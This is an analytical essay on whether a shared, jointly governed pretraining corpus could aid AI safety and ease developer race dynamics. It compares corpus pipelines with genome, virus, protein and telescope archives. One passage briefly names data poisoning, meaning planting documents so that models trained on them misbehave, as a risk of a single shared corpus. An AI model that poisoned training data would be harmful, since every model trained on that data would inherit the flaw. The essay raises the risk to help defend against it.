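# Could a jointly governed pretraining data commons improve AI safety and reduce race dynamics?

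## What a pretraining data commons is and what it is supposed to do

A pretraining data commons is a shared, curated body of text (a corpus) on which several AI developers train their language models, under rules that users and contributors help to set. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building such a model. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Post-training then uses tasks, feedback and worked examples to turn the result into a usable assistant or agent. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, so the choice of documents in the corpus affects safety as well as performance.

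The leading developers have no such commons. Each builds its own corpus and keeps it private. Anyone judging a proposal for a shared corpus therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from training experiments, the open corpora that smaller developers use, and the data archives of genomics and astronomy.

### How developers make a corpus

Pretraining data comes mostly from the web. It is collected by crawlers, programs that follow links and save pages, and many developers start with Common Crawl, a free public archive of such pages. Developers usually keep what they do next secret. An exception is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data.

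The Olmo team took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl and stripped out the page code, leaving 252.6 billion plain-text documents. They then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols, too few letters or repetitive text, and pages in languages other than English. This cut the total by almost 85 per cent, to 38.8 billion.

The team then removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents. A looser comparison caught near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, and removed another 23 per cent. A third pass cut boilerplate that recurred inside otherwise distinct documents. This left 9.7 billion documents, which the team sorted into 24 topics and 20 bands of estimated quality.

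The last step is mixing, which means deciding how much of each kind of text the model will read. The team had a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles. They trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and used the results to predict how other mixtures would perform. Then they searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. The final mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens. Code tripled, from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, because the model saw much of it more than once.

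Each of these steps favours some kinds of text over others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, reviewed the standard cleaning rules at the Chinese company Meituan and found that several of them discard good technical writing. One rule, meant to catch garbled text, drops any page whose ratio of alphabetic characters falls below 0.8, but this also removes pages of formulas. The team lowered that threshold to 0.26, loosened two other rules, deleted five more, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. Their version kept 87.3 per cent of 39.1 billion documents, while the traditional rules would have kept 32.6 per cent.

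Three-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of the finished corpus averaged 48.1 per cent on ten benchmarks, against 46.3 per cent for the best rival public corpus. That modest gain reflects changes to deduplication and sampling as well as to the rules. The retention figures matter more here because two competent teams can start from the same crawl and disagree about more than half of it. Whoever sets the thresholds for a shared corpus sets them for every model trained on it.

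### Why each developer works alone

European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Both list Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, private third-party datasets, user data and text written by other models, and Anthropic's also lists "acquired physical texts". So the two rivals clean some of the same raw material separately, and other companies repeat the work. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes another full pipeline over Common Crawl, with its own text extraction, cleaning rules, deduplication, safety classifier and two quality filters.

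Developers duplicate this labour partly because they regard the result as an asset. When California passed a law requiring public summaries of training data, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The law firm Goodwin (2026) summarises the fuller argument that the quality and uniqueness of the data are central to a model's performance and its maker's competitive advantage, so developers invest heavily in finding good data.

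As a plaintiff, xAI has an incentive to make this claim. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied. But their statements were very general, so their compliance is poor evidence that the details are worthless. Anthropic calls the training data of a recent model a "proprietary mix". The Meituan results also give the claim some support, since curation alone produced a measurable difference between models of identical design.

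Lawsuits are the other reason developers disclose little about their training data. Google and Meta once described theirs fairly openly. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), which records a meeting of 30 dataset builders and scholars, lists copyright litigation among the factors that ended this. A developer that joined a commons would reveal a good deal about its models' training data to its rivals and possibly to its opponents in court.

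Smaller developers already share pretraining data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens from four public sources. The team relied on the publishers' cleaning and added three light filters, which saved it most of the work described above. But two of the sources, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, overlap because both derive from Common Crawl, and the team did not remove the duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices, reports that deduplicating a comparable pool removed 11.6 per cent of its tokens, mostly because of overlap between datasets derived from Common Crawl. Since nobody is in charge of the combined data, every team that combines these corpora must find and fix this problem itself.

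### Open access and a governed commons

A file that anyone may download is not yet a commons in the sense used here. The distinction comes from the study of pastures and fisheries, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, carries it over to AI. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture that all herders may use without limit. Each herder gains the full value of one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders ruin the pasture. The political economist Elinor Ostrom replied that this is a picture of open access, a pasture with no rules. Many real shared resources have lasted for centuries because a bounded group of users makes rules and enforces them. (She distilled eight design principles from such cases, which come up again under governance.)

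Unlike grass on a shared pasture, a corpus isn't used up when people copy it, but its maintenance can fall short. Somebody must clean and document the data, pay for storage and downloads, track licences, process removal requests and answer legal claims. This takes money and skilled people, and a developer can use the corpus without contributing either. If enough developers do this, maintenance stops. The files remain, but consent lapses, errors go uncorrected and new test questions leak into the data.

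Legal work may be the hardest part to leave to volunteers. Deciding whether a single document is out of copyright can require a separate analysis for each country. Baack and colleagues note that many open projects have no legal entity that could take responsibility for such decisions or protect contributors from lawsuits. A body with paying members could afford lawyers, but it would have to exclude non-payers, including many outside researchers who might otherwise spot its mistakes.

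### Three designs

Proposals for shared training data differ mainly in whom they let in and who makes the rules. Three designs cover most of the range.

| Design | Who decides | Who may use the data |
|---|---|---|
| Open corpus | The organisation that publishes it | Anyone |
| Members' archive | The members, by vote or through a board they choose | Developers that join and accept common rules |
| Sole-supplier trust | Trustees of a public body, acting for the public | Developers that agree to train on nothing else |

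Open corpora include Common Corpus and the training data for Olmo 3. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is either free of copyright or openly licensed, at most a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic each report using. An open corpus is a commons only if its publisher gives users a say in how it is run. Either way, the publisher has little control over users, because it cannot refuse anyone access or take back copies.

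Garrido-Merchán would class a members' archive as a club good, available to members under set conditions. The archive can charge fees, require contributions and expel members that break the rules. Its weakness is that members can still train their models on any other data they hold, so it governs only part of what those models learn.

The sole-supplier trust closes that gap. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national public body that would scrape the web itself, license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and check that those developers had trained only on its data. Of the three designs, this one gives the curator the most control over what goes into a model's training. It is also the most demanding, because it needs a way to verify what a model was trained on and a law or inducement strong enough to make developers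 give up the private, user-derived and synthetic data that feature heavily in the European summaries.

### The claims and what would test them

Supporters of a commons expect four benefits, and critics have one main fear. Developers already do some work in these areas, so the fair comparison in each case is with current practice.

The first expected benefit is better filtering of hazardous material. If no document in the corpus explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible, a model has less to draw on when somebody asks. A shared body could afford specialists and a filter that no small developer could build alone. But developers already screen their data for safety, as OpenAI and the JoyAI-LLM Flash team report. The claim therefore requires two results. First, models trained on filtered text must know less of the dangerous material while keeping their ordinary abilities, and neither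 a little extra training nor a web search can restore the missing knowledge. Second, the shared filter must catch hazards that large developers' own filters miss.

Records of provenance, meaning where a document came from, under what terms and what was done to it, are currently poor. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, Dublin, 2026) examined 39 of the European summaries and found that no developer named the specific sites it crawls. Most of those that cited Common Crawl left out the version, so an outsider cannot work out which pages they used. A commons would succeed here if an outsider could pick a document and learn whether a given model had trained on it, and if a withdrawn document were excluded from every member's next training run. Even a perfect catalogue of the archive would be much less useful if members also trained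 on large amounts of unrecorded text.

A corpus is contaminated when it contains material that distorts a model or its test results, most obviously benchmark answers, which let a model score well from memory. The *MobileLLM-R2* team searched their data for any run of 13 tokens that also occurred in a test item, and deleted 2.3 million documents. Other developers may do the same, but outsiders can seldom tell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. A good trial of whether a commons reduces contamination would compare models' scores on a public benchmark with their scores on fresh questions of matched difficulty, written after the corpus closed. Models trained on the commons should lose fewer points on the fresh questions than other models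 do. If they lose just as many, the answers are getting in by some other route, perhaps as paraphrases or during post-training.

The fourth claim concerns race dynamics, meaning competitive pressure that leads developers to trade safety for speed. Suppose two companies each have a model nearly ready and would like three more months to test it. A company that waits while its rival releases may lose customers, investors and staff. So each has a reason to release early, even if both would prefer to wait together. The pressure is worse when being first looks very valuable and when neither company can see what the other is doing. Secret data adds to the pressure if, as xAI contends, it is part of a developer's lead.

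Sharing data might ease the race between AI developers by removing one thing they compete over and getting them used to working under common rules. It might equally intensify the race by lowering the cost of entry and drawing in more companies. The claim that a commons eases the race would be stronger if members tested models for longer before release than comparable non-members, or moved the money they saved on curation into safety work. It would be weaker if they spent the savings on chips or exclusive data and released models as fast as before.

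One concern about a commons is that it would create a single point of failure. Separate corpora have different faults, but a mistaken rule or a successful act of data poisoning (planting documents so that models trained on them misbehave) in a single shared corpus would affect every model at once. In Meituan's case, the traditional thresholds would have removed 21.5 billion documents that the revised ones kept, at the rule-filtering stage alone. Every developer relying on that one corpus would have lost those documents, perhaps without noticing. Some flaws may already be shared, since *OPEN-1B* and *MobileLLM-R2* both inherit the FineWeb-Edu filters. The concern would be confirmed if models from different companies showed the same defect and investigators traced it to common data. It would be much weaker if the additional people examining a shared corpus found such faults sooner than private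 teams find their own, and if the repair then reached models already in use, which is harder than correcting the files.

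## What shared genomic and astronomical archives achieved and where they failed

Biologists and astronomers have pooled data for decades, and their archives are the closest existing analogues to a pretraining data commons. Some are open to anyone, others only to approved users. None bars its users from holding other data, so they provide no test of the sole-supplier trust.

### A release deadline for the human genome

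The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, and it ran from 1990 to 2003. In February 1996, with 99 per cent of the sequencing still to do, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to coordinate the work. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from the transcript, private notes and interviews.

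American rules at the time gave laboratories six months to deposit their data. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had led the sequencing of a nematode worm, wanted laboratories to release data every night. Under the agreement that became known as the Bermuda Principles, large laboratories would post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters on their own websites, preferably daily. They would send finished sequence, checked and annotated, to the public databases immediately. The 1997 meeting raised the threshold for daily release to 2,000 letters.

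Sulston's laboratory, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, kept unchecked data separate, labelled it as incomplete and possibly wrong, and let users decide whether to use it before the finished version arrived. A text commons could likewise separate freshly crawled documents from fully vetted ones and label them so that users can choose.

Daily release let laboratories see one another's progress and avoid sequencing the same region twice. It also kept large centres from mining the data for discoveries before anyone else saw it, and it undercut patents on gene fragments, since nobody can patent what is already public. The objections were mostly about data quality. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly.

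Delegates adopted the Bermuda Principles by a show of hands, which was not binding. Most had no authority to commit their governments, and American law let grant holders seek patents whatever the delegates agreed. The Principles had force because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, which together paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, both wrote the policy into their grants.

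Germany's genome programme let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of drug companies three months' privileged access. In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes wrote that a country with such a policy was, by definition, not taking part in the project. By the 1998 meeting the German ministry had dropped the privilege for its sequencing laboratories. Japan received a similar letter that year, and its laboratories moved towards compliance through an unwritten understanding.

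Compliance was uneven even among those who had agreed. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only once a quarter, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few NIH grant holders ever managed daily release. The project's leaders had a second, less famous rule that may be more useful to someone designing a commons. Laboratories had been reserving regions of the genome that they might never sequence, so from 1997 a centre could reserve only about three times as much as it had released the year before. This made a centre's standing in the project depend on the data it had delivered, which is easier to check than its intentions.

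### The contest with Celera

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter, who had opposed nightly release, announced a company that would sequence the human genome within three years and more cheaply than the public project. The company, soon named Celera Genomics, planned to sell subscriptions to its database and release data every three months. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, when the public side complained that this breached the Bermuda Principles, Venter replied that a company did not have to release any data, and that quarterly release was closer to nightly release than to no release.

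The public project sped up, moving its target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003 and promising a rough draft by 2001. It concentrated the work in five large centres and bought the same new machines Celera was using, while the Wellcome Trust put in more money. The two sides published their drafts together in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project finished in April 2003.

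Public release did not calm this contest and probably sped it up. Celera downloaded the public project's sequence and added it to its own, while keeping most of its own data from the public until 2001. Openness also kept the public project going as a competitor. In June 1998 a US House committee asked whether taxpayers should keep funding work that a company offered to do for free. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH's part of the project, answered largely by pointing to its daily release of data, which Celera would not match. Without that argument, Congress might have left the sequencing to Celera. The acceleration itself resulted from Celera's arrival, though, and nothing in the history suggests that open data led Venter to start the company.

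Working faster lowered the quality of the public project's sequence, at least for a time. The project had aimed for a near-perfect sequence but first released a draft that covered 94 per cent of the genome, with many gaps. Its funders then paid for two more years of work to close them. An AI developer that rushes out a model before testing is complete has no such funder to pay for the missing tests.

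### What temporary ownership cost

Public release did limit how much Celera could earn. The company could charge for a gene only until a public laboratory had sequenced the same gene, and everyone knew that this would happen by 2003. Some genes were subject to Celera's contract terms for a year or two, while others were free from the start. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2010) treated this difference as an experiment and used it to measure how the restriction affected later research.

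The restriction was fairly mild. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial work. But users could not pass it on, and a company that wanted to sell something based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access to data that would cost nothing within two years because, Venter said, they did not want to wait.

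Of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, 1,682 had been held only by Celera. She compared these with other genes also sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications each linking them to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the other genes. Three per cent of Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

That comparison may be biased, because public laboratories had started with genes that already looked medically important and could have left Celera with less interesting ones. Williams counted the papers published on each gene before it was sequenced and found that Celera's genes had indeed attracted less interest. Controlling for those earlier papers reduced the gap to between 20 and 30 per cent.

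She then ran two tests that avoid the problem. In the first, which followed each gene over time, publications on a Celera gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. The second compared the 1,047 Celera genes that public laboratories sequenced in 2002 with the 635 they sequenced in 2003. Earlier papers on a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced, so the timing was close to random. Yearly publications on the two groups soon converged, but knowledge about the later group remained behind through the end of the data, by an amount consistent with permanently losing one year's research.

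Williams notes that society may have gained on balance if the hope of profit drew Celera in and its entry got the whole genome sequenced two years sooner. Her estimate takes Celera's entry as given and measures only the later effects of its terms.

For a training corpus, the study's findings are most relevant to outside research. A members' archive that charged fees and banned redistribution would have terms much like Celera's, which Williams found discouraged research even though academic access was free. The effect probably would not be the same size, because a researcher who needs a particular gene can't use another one instead, whereas many web pages have close substitutes. The prices are a better guide. Companies paid millions for a head start that they knew would expire, so members of a text commons could be expected to keep paying for data that the shared corpus did not yet contain.

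### Three copies of the world's DNA sequences

The finished sequences went to the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, which predates the Genome Project and has outlasted it. Its members are GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. A scientist submits a sequence to any one of them and receives a permanent identifier, called an accession number. The three exchange their records, and each distributes the full collection, as *DDBJ update in 2025* describes. If one government cut its funding or closed its site, the collection would survive on two other continents.

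The INSDC operated under an informal agreement for nearly 40 years. In 2023 the partners signed a founding document that set up three committees, for strategy, procedures and outside stakeholders. In *The INSDC specifications*, Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues (2026) explain why informal practice was no longer enough. Each partner had applied the common standards in its own way, which sometimes confused users. The collaboration also wanted to admit new members, who could not be expected to piece together decades of incremental agreements.

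So the partners wrote the rules down, dividing their holdings into ten types of data, such as raw reads, samples and annotations. For each type, a working group with two representatives from every partner drafted the minimum checks that a record must pass. The partners then voted on each draft or sent it back. No member will accept a record that fails the common checks, though each may add stricter ones. The stakeholders' committee took no part, and Kodama and colleagues write of consulting it "as and when this body meets".

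A text commons could copy much of this, including the permanent identifiers, the minimum standard and the freedom to exceed it. Mirroring protects against data loss but not against bad data, because it copies errors to all three sites too. The collaboration also has almost no control over its users. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* criticises it for anonymous downloads and a near-total lack of governance. This has done little visible harm for most DNA sequences, but it would be much less suitable for a corpus that contained hazardous material.

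### Archives that vet their users

Human genomes linked to medical records can reveal a person's identity and disease risks, so controlled-access archives keep them apart from the open databases. At the NIH's archive, dbGaP, a researcher describes a project, the researcher's institution countersigns and takes responsibility, and a committee checks the plan against what the donors consented to. In April 2025 the NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from its controlled-access data.

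UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, has a similar procedure, which failed in 2026. When the archive opened to researchers in 2012, approved teams downloaded the data, with names and addresses removed, under a contract that required them to delete it at the end of the project. From 2020 they could analyse some of the data on a cloud platform without downloading it, and in mid-2024 the platform became the normal route for nearly everyone. Researchers could still export their results, but nobody checked whether an exported file held results or participants' records.

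In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found three listings, and its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026) traces all of them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case a postgraduate student who was not on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had done something similar. Alibaba took the listings down, and the charity believes nobody bought the data. It banned the investigators and institutions, wrote to every participant and closed the platform until staff could check each export. An automatic check was due in early 2027.

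The charity had vetted the hospitals, which had approved projects and signed contracts. But it had vetted only institutions and registered researchers, and the people who took the data were neither. Bans came after the data had been taken, and they reached the employers more reliably than the people responsible. No platform can fix the older problem that copies downloaded before 2024 are still on computers around the world. The committee could recommend only that the charity demand their deletion and audit a sample of the replies.

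A pretraining data commons would find it harder to control its data than a medical archive would. Medical researchers can analyze data where it is stored and take away only a table of results. A developer has to run the entire corpus through its own training system, so it needs a full copy unless the commons also owns the computers on which members train. Once members held copies, the commons would depend on contracts and audits, as UK Biobank did in 2012.

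### How GISAID lost its users' trust

GISAID, an archive of influenza and coronavirus sequences, is the closest thing to a members' archive with worldwide reach, though its users do not elect the people who run it. It set out to address a real grievance among laboratories, often in poorer countries, that feared better-equipped groups would publish first on the new virus sequences they shared. GISAID describes its database, launched in 2008, as an alternative to archives like GenBank, where users are anonymous and, in its view, submitters' rights are unprotected. GISAID users must give their names and accept terms that protect submitters, and they may not pass the data on.

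GISAID has been more successful than any open archive at getting people to share. By its own count, the average country places about 90 per cent of its coronavirus sequences only there, and it holds more than 17 million sequences of that one virus. Contributors will evidently accept restrictions on users, and may even insist on them, which matters for a text commons that hopes to attract publishers and authors.

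Disputes over who controlled the GISAID virus database started early. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* reported a legal fight between its co-creators at about the time of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* reported in 2021 that a dozen scientists had complained to the journal about opaque admission, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters over resharing. In 2023 the journal reported that GISAID had cut off researchers who criticised it. GISAID denied this but promised to improve its governance, according to South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

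The most damaging dispute came in 2025, when GISAID stopped supplying data to Nextstrain, a free website that draws family trees of viruses and that health agencies use to spot new variants. Since early 2020, GISAID had given Nextstrain a regularly updated file of all its coronavirus sequences. It ended the updates on 1 October with immediate effect, citing limited resources. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, doubted this explanation because one file could serve several such websites. GISAID offered instead to run Nextstrain's software itself and share the output, but the Nextstrain team did not want to give up control of an analysis that it constantly revises.

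GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives GISAID's own account of four terminated feeds, without naming anyone. One biologist had allegedly shared login details and data with people who had not accepted the terms. The developers of one dashboard had left it out of date for long periods while still receiving the feed. Another developer had promised to show only aggregate figures, then published an interface through which anonymous users could download details of over 17 million viruses. If these accounts are accurate, GISAID had good reason to act in at least the first and third cases, because contributors had shared their data on the promise that this kind of access would not be allowed.

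The fourth case, plainly Nextstrain's, differs from the others in that GISAID alleges no breach of the terms. It says that few people downloaded certain regional data packages Nextstrain prepared, and that the developer never followed up the offer to produce the trees. Bedford and Neher reply that the packages were a by-product, made so that others could reproduce their results, and that the feed existed to keep the public trees current. An archive may reasonably stop a costly service, but ending this one overnight, when health agencies relied on Nextstrain, was a failure of governance whichever account is correct.

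GISAID had some ways to handle disputes. It cites audits with outside expertise, and its Compliance Board heard one developer's appeal and upheld the termination. All four users kept the ordinary access that any registered scientist has. But the evidence stayed private, and GISAID itself wrote the rules, investigated the breaches and announced the verdicts. When Nextstrain (2025) asked it to confirm the facts, GISAID answered that it gives access only to "natural persons, not groups". Its terms did not clearly provide for shared public services that thousands of people depend on, so these services relied on separate agreements that GISAID could end. Much of what was missing appears in Ostrom's design principles for commons, which call for graduated penalties and cheap, accessible ways to settle disputes.

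The feed had not resumed by February 2026, and Bedford and Neher (2026) assumed in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that it never would. Nextstrain still updates its trees weekly from the open databases, but its coverage is poor for countries that submit mainly to GISAID. Because resharing was banned, no other archive held a full copy of the data.

Governments have been slow to build a replacement. Members of the World Health Organization are negotiating how countries will share pathogen samples and sequences, and in May 2026 they extended the talks by a year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that both main proposals rely on existing databases and binding contracts but differ on where the data should be stored and who may share it. Think Global Health argues for a compromise in which anyone may get the data if they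 identify themselves. That would be worth considering for pretraining text as well, because the archive would have a record of its users but little discretion to exclude them.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

While GISAID shows what an archive can do to its users, the Protein Data Bank raises the worry that a single user may gain far more from an open archive than anyone else. American crystallographers set it up in the 1970s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, as Maxson Jones and colleagues note, to share the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Working out one structure by experiment could take months or years. Journals and funders eventually required researchers to deposit their structures. American, European and Japanese centres now run the archive jointly, and anyone can download all of it.

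In 2020 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, entered a system called AlphaFold 2 in a regular blind test of protein structure prediction and beat every academic group by a wide margin. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures from the archive, together with public databases of protein sequences. Every competitor had access to the same data, so DeepMind's advantage came from its engineers, its computing power and the system's design. Because the archive was open, DeepMind could use those strengths to take the lead without first spending decades in the laboratory.

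The public got a lot in return at first. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and by 2022 it had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But it published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the code. When it released the code six months later, it made the trained model available only to academics for non-commercial use, leaving commercial use to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The archive's terms did not require DeepMind to share more.

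Other groups caught up quickly because the training data was still available to them. Teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the start-up Chai Discovery had trained models of broadly similar accuracy before the end of 2024. Drug companies have since sought an advantage from structures they never deposited. In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and others began training a joint model on their private collections, using a method that keeps each company's files on its own computers.

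For a text commons, this suggests that open data shortens a lead without preventing one, and that competition then moves to computing power and private data. It also helps laggards to keep pace, which may or may not be welcome where the worry is a race. (The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have used the Protein Data Bank's own records to study how scientists race each other, which bears on the later question of competition between developers.)

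### Astronomy's delays and common standards

Astronomers have long given teams that propose observations a head start on the data. A team that wins time on a telescope such as Hubble gets exclusive access to its data for a fixed period, after which the archive opens the data to everyone. Hubble's standard period used to be a year and is now six months, and its largest programmes have no exclusive period. The telescope sends its images straight to the archive, so nobody has to persuade astronomers to deposit them.

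In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to make publicly funded research and its data freely available without delay, and NASA considered abolishing the exclusive period on the new James Webb telescope, during which only the astronomers who proposed an observation can use its data. Supporters said that taxpayers had paid for the images and that more people studying them would find more. Many astronomers objected, mainly on grounds of fairness. A large, well-staffed group can analyse a new image in days, and might publish before the student or lecturer with a heavy teaching load who had the original idea. Most smaller Webb programmes kept a one-year exclusive period.

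For years, more than half of the papers published from Hubble data have used archived observations, wholly or in part, so most of the telescope's scientific output involves data that someone else requested. Delaying public release by six months or a year has not prevented this, so a short delay seems a small concession for contributors' cooperation. An AI developer might similarly agree to share a cleaned dataset once the model trained on it had been on sale for a while. The delay would have to be short, though, because a year matters much more in AI than it does for an image of a galaxy.

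Observatories keep their own data, and since 2002 the International Virtual Observatory Alliance has supplied common standards that connect their archives. It maintains a file format for tables, a query language and registries that list which archive holds what. An astronomer can use one query to search archives on several continents for everything within a given distance of a point in the sky. The alliance stores no data and cannot force archives to adopt its standards. They do so because the software astronomers already use will then work with their collections. Competing AI developers might find it easier to agree on a common format for document records than on a common corpus, and a common format would not require them to give up any data.

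The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs the southern sky every few nights, and some of its images capture classified American satellites. Under an arrangement with US security agencies, the observatory encrypts its images and sends them to a secure site in California. Software compares each image with earlier ones, filters out satellites, and sends alerts about anything else that has changed, such as an exploding star. Astronomers receive the complete images only after 80 hours.

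The 80-hour delay does little harm to science. It works because a satellite's position goes out of date and because the agencies know exactly what they want hidden. But a method for altering a pathogen is just as useful to an attacker after 80 hours, and no agency has a full list of the dangerous passages in text. Permanent tiers of access suit such text better than a delay. One proposal, for Biosecurity Data Levels, would set tiers by sorting pathogen data by hazard.

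### What a text commons would lack

The archives differ most in how they penalise misuse and in whether a second copy exists.

| Archive | Main funders | Access rule | Sanction | Backup copies | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | NIH, US Department of Energy, Wellcome Trust, other governments | Public, ideally within a day | Loss of grant or of a place in the project | Full copies in three sequence databases | Anonymous donors |
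| Sequence databases | US and Japanese governments, European states | Open and anonymous | None for users; invalid records refused | Full copies on three continents | Separate controlled archives for human data |
| UK Biobank | Wellcome Trust, British government bodies | Approved projects, now on a closed platform | Ban on researchers and institutions | No public mirror | Names removed; export checks being added |
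| GISAID | Public and private donors | Named individuals who accept its terms | Loss of feed or account | No public mirror; resharing banned | Terms protect submitters' rights |
| Protein Data Bank | US, European and Japanese public funders | Open | Journals refuse papers without deposit | Full copies at partner centres | Little needed |
| Hubble | NASA, European Space Agency | Usually open after six months | Little needed; deposit is automatic | Copies in Europe and Canada | Little needed |
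| Rubin | US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy | Partner scientists first, public after two years | Loss of data rights | Copy in France | Satellites removed from alerts; images held for 80 hours |

Scientists also accept these rules for reasons that mostly do not apply to AI companies. A biologist who deposits a structure gets credit through a paper, and an exclusive period protects the chance to write it. Once the paper is out, the biologist loses little by sharing. A company earns nothing from being cited, and it may lose sales if a rival trains on data that it cleaned. Venter, at Celera, behaved more like an AI developer than the other scientists did, using the public data while selling his own.

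The scientific data was also produced to be shared. Laboratories sequenced DNA under grants that required them to release the data, and Hubble collects observations for an archive. Most text in a training corpus comes from people who wrote it for other purposes and may object to its use. A commons would need their permission, or a legal right to use the text without it, before sharing it.

Above all, the two funders that paid for 90 per cent of human sequencing could insist on data sharing, and could tell Germany to change its policy or leave. Nobody pays for a comparable share of the leading developers' pretraining on condition that they publish the data. A government would need other leverage, from law, its own purchasing or access to publicly owned computers.

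Merck's funding of gene sequencing in the 1990s suggests that companies will sometimes pay for open data voluntarily. In 1994 the drug maker announced that it would fund Waterston's laboratory to sequence fragments of human genes and place them in GenBank within 48 hours, with no early access for Merck. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Maxson Jones and colleagues explain that other companies were seeking broad patents on such fragments, and that a thicket of patents would have obstructed Merck's own drug research. A developer whose rivals held better private data could have the same reason to pay for a shared corpus, though the developer with the best data would have a strong reason to stay out.

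## Assembling a shared corpus that developers would want to use

A developer with good private data will join a commons only if it offers something the developer lacks. Raw web text doesn't qualify, because Common Crawl has given it away for years. So the founders first have to decide what to pool. They could share raw crawls, cleaned text, licensed works, cleaning filters and tools, or only lists of what to include and exclude.

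### What to pool

Developers could most easily agree to share raw crawls, because they wouldn't have to settle what counts as good text and could keep their own cleaning methods. A shared crawler would also spare websites repeated visits from many companies. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages for every visit it sent back to a publisher, while OpenAI crawled 1,091. But a raw crawl does little for safety, since it contains whatever the crawler found.

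Cleaned text saves members far more work, but using it means accepting the curators' decisions about what to keep. Competent teams can disagree widely about those decisions, as they did over Meituan's rules, and a company that trusts its own filters has little reason to accept someone else's.

Licensed works are attractive because a commons could negotiate once with a publisher on behalf of all its members, including small developers that could never afford a deal alone. Works under open licences need no negotiation, but Creative Commons licences bar anyone who passes a work on from adding restrictions, so a members' archive could not forbid its members to redistribute them. Open works are therefore better suited to an open corpus, with the members' archive kept for works under negotiated licences.

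Sharing filters and tools avoids most of the copyright risk because they contain nobody else's writing. A developer can also run a shared filter over its private data, which a shared corpus does not affect. But outsiders cannot see whether the developer ran the filter or how strict a threshold it set.

The least demanding thing for developers to share is a list of works. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* describes a European pilot that registered 6.5 million public-domain and openly licensed works in 18 months. Each entry has a code computed from the file itself, so two developers can recognise the same work without exchanging copies. But such a list doesn't settle whether developers can legally use the works. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions building open models, warns in its *Initial Training Data Catalogue* that including a dataset implies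 no judgement about whether it is legally suitable.

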